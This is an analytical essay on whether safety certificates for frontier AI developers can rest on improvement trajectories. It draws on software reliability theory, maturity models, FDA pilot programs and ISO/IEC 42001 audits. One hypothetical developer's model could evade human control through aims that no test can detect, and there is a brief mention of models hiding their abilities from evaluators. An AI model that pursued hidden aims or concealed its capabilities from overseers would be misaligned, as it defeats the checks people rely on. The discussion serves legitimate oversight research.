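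Running more copies of a model doesn't lower the bound on the public's total risk. A thousand copies build up operating time a thousand times as fast, which lowers the bound for each copy by a factor of a thousand, but there are also a thousand copies that can fail. For a single dangerous fault, it would take 368 calendar years to bring the bound for all copies combined down to B's 0.1% a year, however many copies are running.

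The theorem rests on several assumptions, and most of them are in trouble when a developer replaces its model every few months.

| Assumption | After a new model arrives |
|---|---|
| Engineers know N, or an upper limit on it | Fails. The new model has faults of its own, and nobody has counted them. |
| Removing one fault leaves the others as they were and adds none | Fails. Training a new model can change its behaviour anywhere. |
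| People use the system in the same way throughout | Usually fails, since people try harder tasks on a better model. |
| Engineers notice every failure and remove its cause at once | Doubtful even before the replacement, because people who misuse a model hide what they did with it. |
| Different faults cause different failures | Matters little. Overlapping faults cause fewer failures than the sum allows for. |

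The operating time T also resets to zero. With 100 faults and a new model every three months, the bound on one copy's failure rate falls to one failure every 60 hours and then resets. Parts of the system that the developer doesn't replace, such as the software that controls access to the model, can keep their operating time.

Bishop and Bloomfield found that the bound agreed with a wide range of industrial and experimental data, and suggested that violations of its assumptions might matter less over the long term. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, they derived a less pessimistic version for programs whose faults have widely varying failure rates. Neither point is very reassuring for a model that is in use for only a few months.

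A worse problem is that the theorem covers faults that engineers remove after the first failure, which is too late if that failure is a catastrophe. The theorem can help prevent catastrophes only when the faults that would cause them first appear harmlessly, in tests or near misses.

### Why steady fixing cannot prove that failures are very rare

Suppose, generously, that a developer keeps the same system for years and fixes every fault it finds. Reliability growth modelling estimates a system's reliability from such a record of faults and fixes. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, asked whether this method could show that flight software was safe enough.

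The data came from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after engineers removed the first bug and less than 0.08% after they removed the sixth. Five more repairs had reduced the chance of failure more than a thousandfold, and few certifiers could reasonably require faster improvement.

The target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. For a system that handles ten inputs a second, this means about 3 failures per million billion inputs. Butler and Finelli extended the program's trend and found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. The last bug would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, this time ranged from about 45,000 to 680,000 years, even assuming the trend continued perfectly.

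Faster testing helps, but not enough. If a system handles only one input a minute, testing the same program at a thousand times normal speed would still take 42 years to reveal the last bug that must be found.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this happens. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and engineers remove them. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing one improves reliability less. In their example, a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units between the 40th and the 130th failure. This improvement of a little under fourfold took nearly twelve times as much testing. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused errors only about once every 5,000 years of running.

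Repairs can also do harm, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much. They add that in some large systems reliability eventually levels off, because the next repair is as likely to make things worse as better. If Developer A's hazard rate stopped falling after two years and stayed at 2.5% a year, its ten-year chance of a catastrophe would be about 27%, twice the original figure. At the end of the second year, its record would look the same as that of a developer that was going to keep improving.

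A long period without any failure is better evidence, though it is surprisingly weak on its own. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts with no opinion about a system, and sees it run for a time t0 without failing, should put the chance that it survives a further time t at

t0 / (t0 + t).

The chance of surviving another period as long as the last is therefore one half. An observer with only this evidence would need to see 990 years without a catastrophe to be 99% confident of surviving the next ten, which is roughly the confidence B deserves.

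For most failures, including many that matter, frontier AI doesn't need to be as reliable as flight software. But B, at 0.1% a year, is already close to the level Butler and Finelli call ultrareliable, which is less than one failure in 10 million hours. Other evidence could justify more confidence, such as a good understanding of why the system can't fail in a certain way. The guarantee would then rest mainly on that understanding, and the trend would add little.

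### Replacing a model with a better one

Frontier developers replace their models, so the history of one model has to support a claim about the next. But IEC 61508, the standard that defines safety integrity levels, accepts a record of past use only for an identical system in identical conditions, according to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021).

A developer may prefer to rely on its run of successes, and Littlewood and Strigini have a formula for this too. If nobody knows beforehand how often a development method succeeds, and it has succeeded in all n attempts, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten good models in a row, the eleventh still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. Littlewood and Strigini think the formula is probably optimistic, because successive products are seldom similar enough.

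But the developer may have a better argument, which is that it built the new model specifically to be safer than the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out what such an argument is worth. Let p be the chance that the old system fails when someone calls on it, and let c be the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse. If the assessor knows nothing else, the expected chance that the new system fails could be as high as

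1 − (1 − p) × c.

With probability c, the new system is no worse than the old one, so at worst it is equally bad. With probability 1 − c, it is worse, and since the assessor has no limit on how much worse, in the worst case the new system always fails.

Suppose B replaces its model, and a certifier is 90% sure the new one is no worse. If a year of operation counts as one demand, p is 0.1% and c is 90%. The worst-case chance of a catastrophe next year is then 10.1%, about the same as A's. To keep that chance below 1%, the certifier would have to be just over 99% sure.

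This treats a 10% doubt harshly, and the certifier can often get a lower figure by setting an upper limit on how dangerous the new model could be. If it could be at most ten times as dangerous as the old one, the worst case would be 0.19%. Even complete certainty that the new model was no worse would lower the figure only to 0.1%.

The result is more encouraging when the new system also passes tests. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the new system's worst-case expected chance of failure is 11%. After 10 demands without a failure it is 0.5%, and after 1,000 it is 0.104%. A believable claim of improvement and a fairly modest number of tests can therefore bring the chance of failure nearly down to the old system's level.

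However, the assessor must start with strong confidence in the old system as well as in the improvement. If c is no higher than the assessor's doubt about the old system, the worst case is that the new system always fails, whatever the tests show. In the example above, no number of tests can bring the figure below 0.1%. To get below that, the assessor must give some weight to the possibility that the old system was much better than required, or even faultless. An assessor who put the chance of a faultless old system at 50% could reach 0.0037% after 10,000 demands without a failure.

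Littlewood and colleagues also warn against applying everything believed about the old system to the new one and then updating on the tests. This is too optimistic, although it seems cautious when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. The improvement may have turned a terrible system into a mediocre one that is just good enough to pass the tests, in which case passing them is weaker evidence than the assessor thinks.

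Salako and colleagues compare several kinds of evidence that could justify 90% or 99% confidence in an improvement. The evidence is strongest when the new system is the old one plus an independent safety monitor, because in principle the monitor adds no new failures. Fixing known faults is also good evidence, although some fixes introduce new faults. Using better development methods is weaker evidence, because good methods occasionally produce a bad system. Adding a filter to an existing AI model resembles adding a safety monitor, and training a new model resembles building a system with better methods.

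A long safe record for the old system doesn't always help. In an example about autonomous vehicles, Salako and colleagues find that more failure-free miles in one city at first reduce the number of miles needed in a second, but beyond a certain point they increase it. The assessor's stated beliefs don't rule out that the vehicle is extremely safe in the first city and slightly too dangerous in the second. The researchers expect readers to find this absurd, and advise an assessor in that position to look for evidence that would rule it out.

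A safety record can lose much of its value as evidence when the setting changes, even if the system stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a vehicle that has driven safely through the winter and now faces the summer, which is probably easier. In its example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace only about 120 summer scenarios, and the benefit of further winter driving levels off. The paper leaves changes to the vehicle's software for future work. A developer that releases a new model to new users changes both the system and the setting.

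### When a trajectory does support a guarantee

A certifier can turn a trajectory into a guarantee about future risk if all of these conditions hold:

1. There is an upper limit on today's hazard rate, h0.
2. The hazard for the whole developer is falling. Failures per use fall at a rate r that exceeds the growth in use, g, and there is a lower limit on the difference, r − g.
3. That lower limit holds for the whole period of the guarantee, for reasons that go beyond its having held in the past. The developer must be able to find dangerous faults without waiting for them to cause a catastrophe.
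4. Each new model keeps the hazard rate at or below the promised path. The certifier needs strong evidence for this, and a limit on how dangerous the model could be if that evidence is misleading.

The chance of a catastrophe is then at most 1 − e^(−H), where H is the upper limit on h0 divided by the lower limit on r − g. A guarantee about expected harm also requires r to exceed g by more than the rate at which harm per failure grows. The certifier still has to decide whether the risk is tolerable.

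The first condition is a claim about the developer's current safety level, so the third premise is false as it stands. A trajectory can't replace a level certificate, but it can add a good deal to one. If a certifier knows that a developer's hazard rate is at most 1% a year and nothing else changes, the chance of a catastrophe over ten years could be as high as 9.5%. If the certifier also knows that the rate will at least halve every year, the chance is at most 1.4% over any period, however long.

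A certifier who can't defend such a long forecast could issue a shorter certificate. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) describes this approach for aircraft. A successful type of airliner may make a hundred million flights or more, but test pilots might make only a thousand before it enters service. At the start, the authorities need confidence only in, say, the first six months and the few aircraft that will fly then. Six months without a failure can support the next certificate, for a larger fleet.

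Researchers have since developed a formal version for autonomous vehicles. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes basing the size of each deployment stage on a cautious estimate of the chance of completing the next period of operation without a failure. An AI developer could release a model to a few users first and add more as evidence accumulates, but much of that evidence would not apply to the next model. The first certificate would also have to rely on evidence about the model's current risk, since the model would have no operating record yet.

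## Maturity models and the capacity to improve

A guarantee requires some reason to expect that improvement will continue. The reason given in the fourth premise is that organisations with good processes for improving keep improving. Software companies have been graded on such processes since the early 1990s, so there is some evidence of how useful the grades are.

### The Capability Maturity Model

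In the 1980s the US Department of Defense wanted a way to judge software contractors before hiring them. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University, which the department funded, developed the Capability Maturity Model (CMM) for this purpose. Watts Humphrey, who led the early work, drew on quality methods from manufacturing (Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, 2011, *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*). Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI) replaced the CMM in 2002 and now belongs to ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors.

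Both models have five maturity levels, which grade how well an organisation defines, measures and improves its processes. The names below come from the original model.

| Level | Name | What an appraiser looks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial | Nothing in particular. Processes may exist, but staff don't use them uniformly. |
| 2 | Repeatable | Teams plan and track their projects, and use the same basic processes each time. |
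| 3 | Defined | The organisation has written standards and trains everyone in them. |
| 4 | Managed | The organisation measures its processes and its products, and uses the figures to control the work. |
| 5 | Optimizing | The organisation looks for the causes of its defects and keeps changing its processes to remove them. |

An organisation reaches a level by following most of the practices listed for it, and none of those practices limits how many defects a product may have. Even at the higher levels, the organisation sets its own numerical targets. *High Maturity* (Young, Stoddard and Konrad, 2007), a set of SEI slides on how to recognise the top levels, covers the practice of setting "quantitative objectives for quality and process performance" and suggests writing down, among other things, the percentage improvement that the organisation wants. A company with 1,000 serious defects a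 year could aim for 900, and one with ten could aim for nine. Both can be at level 5 if they have the right processes for reaching their targets.

Level 5 is therefore close to the kind of trajectory certificate that is based on having the means to improve. It certifies that the organisation can find out what is going wrong and change how it works. The appraiser doesn't have to judge the quality of any particular product.

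### Maturity and defects

The grades would still be useful if mature organisations reliably made better products. *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) studied 30 software products from one large IT firm. Higher maturity was associated with higher quality. Maturity itself took more effort, but the better quality reduced rework so much that the mature projects needed less time and effort overall.

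An earlier conference paper by the same researchers, *The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement* (Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan, 1998), explains the method. It also studied 30 products, following one division of a firm from 1984 to 1996. A regression related the logarithm of quality, measured through defects, to the logarithm of maturity, controlling for each product's size and complexity. Each 1% gain in quality went with 0.45% less development time and 0.61% less effort.

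Their other result is less helpful to the fourth premise. Quality rose with each round of process improvement, but by less each time, and they suggest that the first efforts may bring much of the benefit. Suppose, for illustration, that defects are inversely proportional to the maturity level. Moving from level 1 to level 2 would then halve them, but moving from level 4 to level 5, the highest level, would remove only a fifth. The claim that Developer A halves its risk every year is much stronger than a claim of diminishing gains.

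The 2011 study covers 7,545 defects in an inventory management system of 7.7 million lines of code, which one firm built over twenty years as the firm rose from level 1 to level 5. The researchers examined how likely a defect was to be severe, meaning it crashed the system or stopped it from doing its job. With other variables at their averages, each additional level was associated with a drop in the share of severe defects of about 3 percentage points among those found during development and about 14 points among those found after release.

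The gains were uneven. The severe share of development defects changed between level 1 and level 5 as follows.

| Kind of project | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 69% | 44% |
| More complex | 66% | 45% |
| Less complex | 61% | 60% |
| Clear requirements | 64% | 47% |
| Unclear requirements | Little difference | Little difference |

The last row matters most for AI. When the software's requirements were unclear, a disciplined process did little to make development defects less severe. After release, however, the researchers found no significant sign that unclear requirements weakened the benefit of a disciplined process.

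These are respectable results, and careful work probably makes some difference, but selection could explain part of them. All three papers follow firms that chose to pursue maturity and kept good enough records to study. A firm that stalled at level 2 and lost its customer would be less likely to appear in a journal. The 2011 study avoids comparing firms that might differ in many other ways, but over twenty years a firm's tools and its knowledge of the customer also improve. Harter and colleagues tested for effects of team experience, turnover and size, and found none significant. The data include thousands of defects but only one climb from level 1 to level 5.

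The firm took twelve years to reach level 3, then dropped back to level 2 in the thirteenth before recovering. A certifier therefore can't treat a maturity level as permanent.

Evidence from several firms is harder to interpret. Agrawal and Chari studied 37 level 5 projects at four organisations and found that most of the factors thought to drive effort, quality and development time mattered less in these projects. This suggests that mature organisations are more predictable. The sample included no projects from lower levels, however, so the study can't establish how much better mature organisations are. Managers at Hewlett-Packard set out to cut defects tenfold. The 2011 paper reports that defect density fell sixfold in nine years, but that critical and serious defects, the relevant measure for catastrophic risk, fell only by a factor of 2.5.

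### James Bach's objections

The best-known attack on the model is *The Immaturity of CMM*, a 1994 essay by the software tester James Bach. He argued that the model had little evidence and no real theory behind it, and that it credited processes with what talented people had achieved. He pointed to successful Silicon Valley companies that would have been rated level 1. He also thought that companies would start pursuing the level for its own sake instead of trying to improve.

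The SEI's answer on talent, in its 1993 description of the model, was that an organisation whose success depends on particular people has no basis for long-term improvement, since those people may not be there for the next project. This is fair, and particularly relevant to AI companies, whose safety researchers often leave for competitors. The later studies of defects partly answer the complaint about evidence, but they didn't persuade everybody. Paulk, the lead author of the 1993 description, still called belief in the approach "widespread, but not universal" in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (2005).

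Bach's point about pursuing levels is the hardest to answer. The defect studies come from a firm whose customer audited the data and had strong reason to care about the software, so they are poor evidence about a company that wants level 5 mainly for marketing.

### Appraising the developer instead of the product

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has tried something close to certifying an organisation's ability instead of its product. In July 2017 it began piloting software precertification, or Pre-Cert, for software that is itself a medical device, such as an app that helps diagnose a disease. The FDA thought a 1976 device law was too slow for software that developers update constantly, and AI regulators have much the same complaint.

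Under the plan, the FDA would first carry out an "Excellence Appraisal" of the developer. A developer that showed a strong culture of quality would then get a shorter review of each product and would have to monitor its performance in use. FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) states the underlying premise that consistent and rigorous use of appropriate processes results in safe and effective software. This is stronger than the fourth premise because it means that the developer will make good products, not only that it will keep improving.

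The pilot had nine participants. A federal law on paperwork requires approval from the White House budget office before an agency collects the same information from ten or more.

The FDA first went back to applications it had already reviewed and tried replacing some of the usual software documents with a summary of the developer's appraisal. Its reviewers could work with a detailed report, or with a bare statement that the developer was precertified if they weren't expected to look any further. Summaries with a level of detail between the two raised more questions than they answered. This is a warning for certificate designers, because most certifiers would probably like to publish a page or two of reassuring summary.

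The FDA then tried the approach on new applications, alongside the normal review. It could use only one legal route, meant for new types of device, and few of the nine companies' products qualified. Any special rules it made for a participant's device would also have applied to equivalent devices from unappraised companies. It also could not make participants supply more information than existing law required.

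The appraisal results were too vague to support decisions because the FDA had deliberately not fixed the criteria in advance. The agency collected 250 indicators and metrics on topics such as complaints, defects and security, but struggled to make them consistent across companies. It did learn that figures showing whether a process worked over time were more informative than the written procedures alone. The most mature companies could point to specific cases in which they had used such figures to change a process and make a device safer.

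In September 2022 the FDA ended the pilot and concluded that the approach was "not practical to implement" under its existing powers. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* quotes an expert who felt vindicated because they had warned the agency early on that it lacked the authority.

The FDA's findings also went beyond American device law. The agency concluded that an appraisal of the organisation could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that those reviews were especially valuable for novel or higher-risk devices. Even for low-risk devices, it said it needed more work before it could identify any for which the appraisal alone would be enough. It still suggested using appraisals at every level of risk to make product reviews fewer and shorter.

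A frontier AI model is novel, and its developer is certifying it because the risk may be high. If the FDA was right about medical software, frontier models are among the products for which appraising the developer is least acceptable as a substitute for appraising the model.

### The Voluntary Improvement Program

A second FDA scheme, the Voluntary Improvement Program, has lasted longer, probably because it relies less on maturity. It grew out of a 2018 pilot and uses a version of CMMI adapted for medical devices. The Medical Device Innovation Consortium (MDIC), a public-private partnership, runs the program, and ISACA certifies the appraisers. They visit a manufacturing site every year and check on its progress every quarter. The site chooses which quality measures to report.

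FDA's *Fostering Medical Device Improvement* (2023) describes the benefits for participating manufacturers. When a participating site changes how it makes an approved high-risk device, it can send the FDA a shorter notice, and the agency aims to review changes that improve quality within 10 days instead of 30. The agency aims to review a move of production to another participating site within 25 days, compared with a normal limit of 180 days for most such devices. It may also consider the appraisal when deciding which factories to inspect.

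The same law still applies to the product. Devices that needed approval still need it, manufacturers must still report safety problems and recalls, and the FDA can inspect any participating site and take enforcement action. A site normally needs a good compliance record to join. Some sites without a record can take part, but the FDA may withhold some benefits until it verifies that they comply. If a safety problem goes unresolved or leads to serious injury or death, the FDA can restrict the benefits or recommend removing the site.

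The appraisers don't check compliance. The programme issues no rating or certificate, so nobody can put a maturity level on the box that patients might mistake for a statement about the device.

It is less clear whether the programme makes devices safer. MDIC's *Voluntary Improvement Program (VIP)* reports that more than 86% of participants say the appraisal benefited product quality. The participants are volunteers with good records, and the scheme gives them faster reviews, so the figure mainly shows that they like it.

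The FDA has a similar voluntary programme for drug factories, partly because the industry resisted something stricter. The agency had wanted manufacturers to submit certain quality metrics. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Announces Third Year of Voluntary Quality Management Maturity Prototype Assessment Program* (2026), companies and others strongly opposed this, and the FDA retreated to voluntary pilots that eventually became maturity assessments. The programme evaluated nine establishments in 2024, its first year. AI regulators may face the same choice between requiring metrics and accepting voluntary assessments, and a maturity grade is a poor substitute for the metrics.

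### Two maturity tools for AI

Both of the FDA's schemes left a gap between how well an organisation works and how good its product is. In June 2026, researchers published two tools meant to address this gap in AI.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, grade process and outcome separately. Their framework divides an AI project into stages, from choosing the problem to monitoring the finished system, and each stage into topics. For each topic, the assessor gives one grade for what the team did and another for the result, on a four-step scale from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading". One topic is whether the system suits the organisation. A team that studied existing practice and won everyone's agreement could get the top grade for process but the bottom grade for outcome if the old way of working was better.

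This improves on a single maturity level because an assessor can record that a developer did everything properly and still got a bad result. The researchers don't claim to have shown that good processes cause good outcomes. They say that showing this would take long studies in several fields.

Their trials tested only half of the idea. They interviewed staff about two systems, a tool for tagging business documents and one for allocating housing assistance, but collected no data on how well either system performed. They also showed the framework to six experts. One thought it less applicable to general-purpose AI, which is what frontier developers build. Another couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance.

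*CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) presents the other tool, which adjusts the required maturity to the harm a failure could do. It is designed for AI that controls physical things, such as robots and driverless cars. It starts from an audit against ISO/IEC 42001, divided into 159 questions. For each question, the assessor scores the practice from 0 to 4 on five counts, including monitoring and improvement. Rules then convert the scores into one of five maturity levels, much like those of the CMM. An unresolved breach of the standard limits the level, even if the other scores are high.

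The required level rises with the possible physical impact and with how critical the practice is to safety or security. Using public records, the researchers tested the tool on the Cruise robotaxi that struck a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023 and then tried to pull over with the person still underneath. They rated Cruise's practice for controlling the car after a collision at the lowest level, although a practice that critical required at least the second-highest. They already knew about the accident, so the test shows that the tool can describe a failure, but not that it would have predicted one.

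The researchers also invented a robotics company and audited its fictional records. The company met the standard on 143 of the 159 questions (90%). Only 49 of those 143 answers (34%) showed what the researchers considered high assurance, and under other reasonable definitions the share ranged from 22% to 46%. These percentages apply only to a fictional company, but they illustrate how a company can meet nearly all of a standard even when its monitoring is weak.

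Making the required maturity depend on the severity of the possible harm is sensible, because it would stop a developer from using the same light process for a chatbot and for a model that could help to make a weapon. But Surve and colleagues state that reaching the target does not by itself establish that a system is safe. The scale also stops at its fifth level, however severe the harm could be.

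### A level 5 developer with an unsafe system

Suppose that a third invented developer, C, has reached the highest maturity level. It is building a model that could evade human control if its aims were wrong, and no known process can reliably detect or prevent wrong aims in a model that capable. That last assumption may be false of real models, but nobody can currently rule it out.

C deserves its level 5 rating. It plans its training runs, follows written standards and trains its staff in them. It counts the harmful behaviours that its tests reveal, traces each to a cause and changes its training to remove that cause. The counts fall every year.

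C can write down a requirement that the model must not work against the people in charge of it, but C has no test that would show whether a highly capable model meets it. This is a worse problem than the unclear requirements in the 2011 study, because the customer there could eventually see whether the software worked.

In this example, C has two sources of risk. Ordinary failures, which its processes can find, start with a hazard rate of 2% a year, and C halves that rate every year. Wrong aims that its processes can't find add a constant 5% a year.

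| Years from now | Hazard rate C can measure | Actual hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% a year | 7% a year |
| 1 | 1% a year | 6% a year |
| 2 | 0.5% a year | 5.5% a year |
| 5 | 0.06% a year | 5.06% a year |

After five years, C has cut the risk it can measure by 97% and its actual risk by 28%. Extending the measured trend would give about a 3% chance of a catastrophe over ten years, when the actual chance is about 41%.

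Neither of the new tools would justify certifying C, even though C could meet CEDAR-42001's strictest target for every practice. If process and outcome were scored separately, C would get top marks for process, but an honest assessor would have to leave the outcome score for the most important topic blank. That missing score should be enough reason to refuse C a safety certificate.

A company as careful as C might not go ahead. A mature organisation should notice, sooner than a careless one would, that it has no way of testing its most important requirement, which is a good reason to want frontier developers to be mature. But a level 5 organisation sets its own objectives, and it can keep its grade while it carries on building.

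## Continual improvement in ISO management-system standards

Far more companies hold ISO certificates than maturity-level ratings. Over a million organisations in 189 countries use ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, according to ANSI's *ISO 9001:2026*. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has similar standards for environmental harm (ISO 14001), injuries and illness at work (ISO 45001) and AI (ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023). All four require continual improvement. If organisations with good processes for improving do keep improving, as the fourth premise claims, then certified organisations should keep improving. Researchers have checked some certified organisations against records of injuries, pollution and lawbreaking.

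### Plan, do, check, act

ISO's management-system standards treat management as a repeating cycle. An organisation plans what it wants to achieve, does the work, checks the results and acts on whatever went wrong. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician, popularised the cycle in manufacturing.

The four standards also share a set of clauses, which ISO calls the Harmonised Structure. The clauses correspond roughly to the cycle.

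| Clause | Step | What the organisation has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Plan | Decide which activities the system covers and whose needs it must consider |
| 5. Leadership | Plan | Adopt a policy and give people responsibility for it |
| 6. Planning | Plan | Assess risks and set objectives |
| 7. Support | Do | Provide staff, training and documents |
| 8. Operation | Do | Carry out the plans |
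| 9. Performance evaluation | Check | Measure results, audit itself and have top management review the system |
| 10. Improvement | Act | Correct failures and keep improving the system |

New editions of ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 came out in 2026. BPMA's *ISO 9001 and 14001 2026 Updates* (2026) describes the core requirements of both as unchanged, and Nimonik's *ISO 9001:2026* confirms that ISO 9001 keeps the structure it shares with other ISO management-system standards. Omnex (2026) lists a new, explicit requirement for a culture of quality among the key changes to ISO 9001.

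None of these standards sets a limit on harm. ISO (2026) describes every requirement in the final draft of the new ISO 9001 as generic and intended for any organisation, whatever its size or product. The same text has to suit a bakery and a maker of aircraft parts, so it could hardly set a maximum number of defects. ISO 45001 likewise doesn't specify an acceptable number of injuries. Such limits have to come from the law, customers or the organisation itself.

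### Developer A applies for a certificate

Suppose that Developer A, with its 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, wants a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. It would go through these steps:

1. A decides which parts of the company and which AI systems the management system will cover.
2. It adopts an AI policy and writes down how it will tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Imagine that it accepts any yearly chance of catastrophe below 12%.
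3. It assesses its risks, chooses measures to reduce them and has a manager formally accept the risk that remains. It also sets objectives, such as finishing every incident investigation within 30 days.
4. It runs the system for a while, audits itself and presents the results to top management.
5. An outside certifier carries out a stage 1 audit, mainly of A's documents and readiness. In stage 2 the auditors interview staff and sample records, to see whether A does what the standard and its own documents require.
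6. The auditors record each unmet requirement as a nonconformity. A major one, which casts doubt on whether the system can work, blocks the certificate until A corrects it. For a minor one, an acceptable plan is enough.
7. A receives a certificate that normally lasts three years. The auditors return at least once a year to check parts of the system, and carry out a recertification audit before the certificate expires.

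A could pass every step without reducing its 10% risk. The auditors might think the 12% limit is far too high, but the standard sets no lower limit for them to enforce. ISO/IEC 42001 does require A to assess how its systems could affect individuals and society, so A would have to document the possible catastrophe, but it could then accept the risk.

A would not necessarily lose its certificate for missing an objective either. If investigations took 45 days instead of the target of 30, A would have to notice, find out why and respond. It could hire more investigators, or decide that 30 days had been unrealistic and change the target.

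The continual improvement clause in ISO/IEC 42001 is a single sentence that requires the organisation to keep making its AI management system more suitable, adequate and effective. ISO defines effectiveness as how far an organisation carries out its plans and gets the results it planned, so a company with modest plans can be highly effective. ISO 14001 and ISO 45001 are somewhat stricter because they link improvement to environmental performance and to safety at work. But none of these standards sets a baseline or a rate, and improvement can pause and resume.

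Developer B, whose risk stays at 0.1% a year, could keep the same certificate by improving its training and records. A developer whose risk doubled every year as its models became more capable could also keep it, if its managers kept reviewing and accepting the higher risk. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is therefore a trajectory certificate only in the weaker sense that the developer has the means to improve.

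This design makes sense for a factory, because its managers usually know better than a standards committee what needs fixing first. The law also sets a minimum level for factories. A company certified under ISO 14001 must commit to obeying environmental law, which often includes numerical limits on pollution. The American state laws on frontier AI contain no such limits, so A's own 12% might be the only figure available.

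### Controls, scope and certifiers

ISO/IEC 42001 is more specific than ISO 9001 in that its Annex A lists 38 controls, or safeguards, in nine groups. Their subjects include policies, staff roles, data, impact assessments, the life cycle of AI systems, and relations with suppliers and customers. Among the controls are a way for staff to report concerns and a plan for telling users about incidents.

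Organisations don't have to adopt all 38 controls, and they can add their own. Each writes a statement of applicability, which lists its chosen controls and explains why it included some and left out others. Two companies can therefore hold the same certificate with different safeguards, and a reader can't tell without seeing their statements. None of the 38 is specific to biological weapons or loss of control. A developer could test for these dangers under the general control on verification, but it would decide for itself how demanding the tests should be.

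The scope can also be narrow. The AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the certified "organisation" may be one department of a larger company. A new firm that is not yet fully operational would have no record of improvement, but the FAQ says it might still get a certificate if it can show that suitable policies and procedures exist.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for bodies that certify AI management systems (ISO/IEC, 2025). The client still pays the certifier, but the certifier may not sell the client advice on managing AI or risk, nor carry out the client's internal audits. During an audit, the certifier may point out opportunities for improvement but may not recommend particular solutions.

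Each auditor needs at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, at least one year related to AI, and 24 hours of training in auditing. The team must be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. These qualifications are reasonable for judging a management system, but they would not equip anyone to dispute a frontier developer's view of whether its model is hiding its abilities. METR's specialists found that difficult even with much better access.

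Before the audit, the client tells the certifier what information it can't show because it is confidential, possibly including source code and raw data. The certifier decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that information, and must not proceed if it can't. This is reasonable, since an auditor can check whether A investigates its incidents without reading its code. But the rule is much weaker than the terms of METR's second review, which let METR disclose any redactions. The two items that ISO/IEC 42006 adds to the required contents of a certificate don't include a note of what the client withheld.

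The two items are still useful. The version of the statement of applicability at least lets a customer know which document to request. The notice that the certificate does not authorise the company to label its products should help prevent people from mistaking the certificate for a product certificate.

### Anthropic's certificate

Anthropic was among the first frontier developers to get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It announced the certification on 13 January 2025, six months before ISO/IEC 42006 appeared. Schellman issued the certificate, and its chief executive, Desai, has since warned customers not to read too much into assessments with a limited scope.

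In the announcement, Anthropic (2025) described the certificate as independent validation that it had "a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks", which fairly describes what the standard covers. The announcement also lists rigorous testing and monitoring to verify that systems behave as intended as one of the framework's main elements. The certificate can support only the claim that Anthropic had a process for checking whether its systems behave as intended, though a reader could easily take the announcement to mean that they do.

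The announcement doesn't state the certificate's scope, although Anthropic says there that it has put the certificate on its Trust Center, a website for customers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (21 October 2025) doesn't state the scope either.

The gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters for contractors' chats opened four months after the announcement. On the normal schedule, the certifier, Schellman, would have made at least one annual visit before the gap closed. Schellman could have been careful and still missed the gap, because auditors sample records to see whether procedures are working. They would have had no particular reason to test the filters on one group of chats, which may have been outside the scope anyway. Clause 10 requires a company to correct such a gap after finding it, so a certified company can have one and still conform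 to the standard.

### Europe's objection

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure, to have a quality management system. European officials decided that ISO/IEC 42001 was not sufficient to meet this requirement.

The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, an October 2024 brief from the European Commission's scientific service, states that some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 are worth reusing but that the standard as a whole does not align with the Act. It explains that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. The brief also calls for more attention to the product itself, from its conception to its use by customers. The European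 Commission's *General FAQ* likewise gives the mismatch in goals and definitions as the reason for requesting a new standard.

An employer that screens job applicants with AI, for example, risks being sued. It could reduce that risk by buying insurance or quietly settling complaints, but neither would help the people it had wrongly rejected. The gap between what the company could lose and what the public could lose is even wider for catastrophic risks, because the public's losses can exceed everything the company owns.

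ISO/IEC 42001 does require a company to assess effects on individuals and society, so the objection is slightly overstated. But the company decides how much weight to give those effects.

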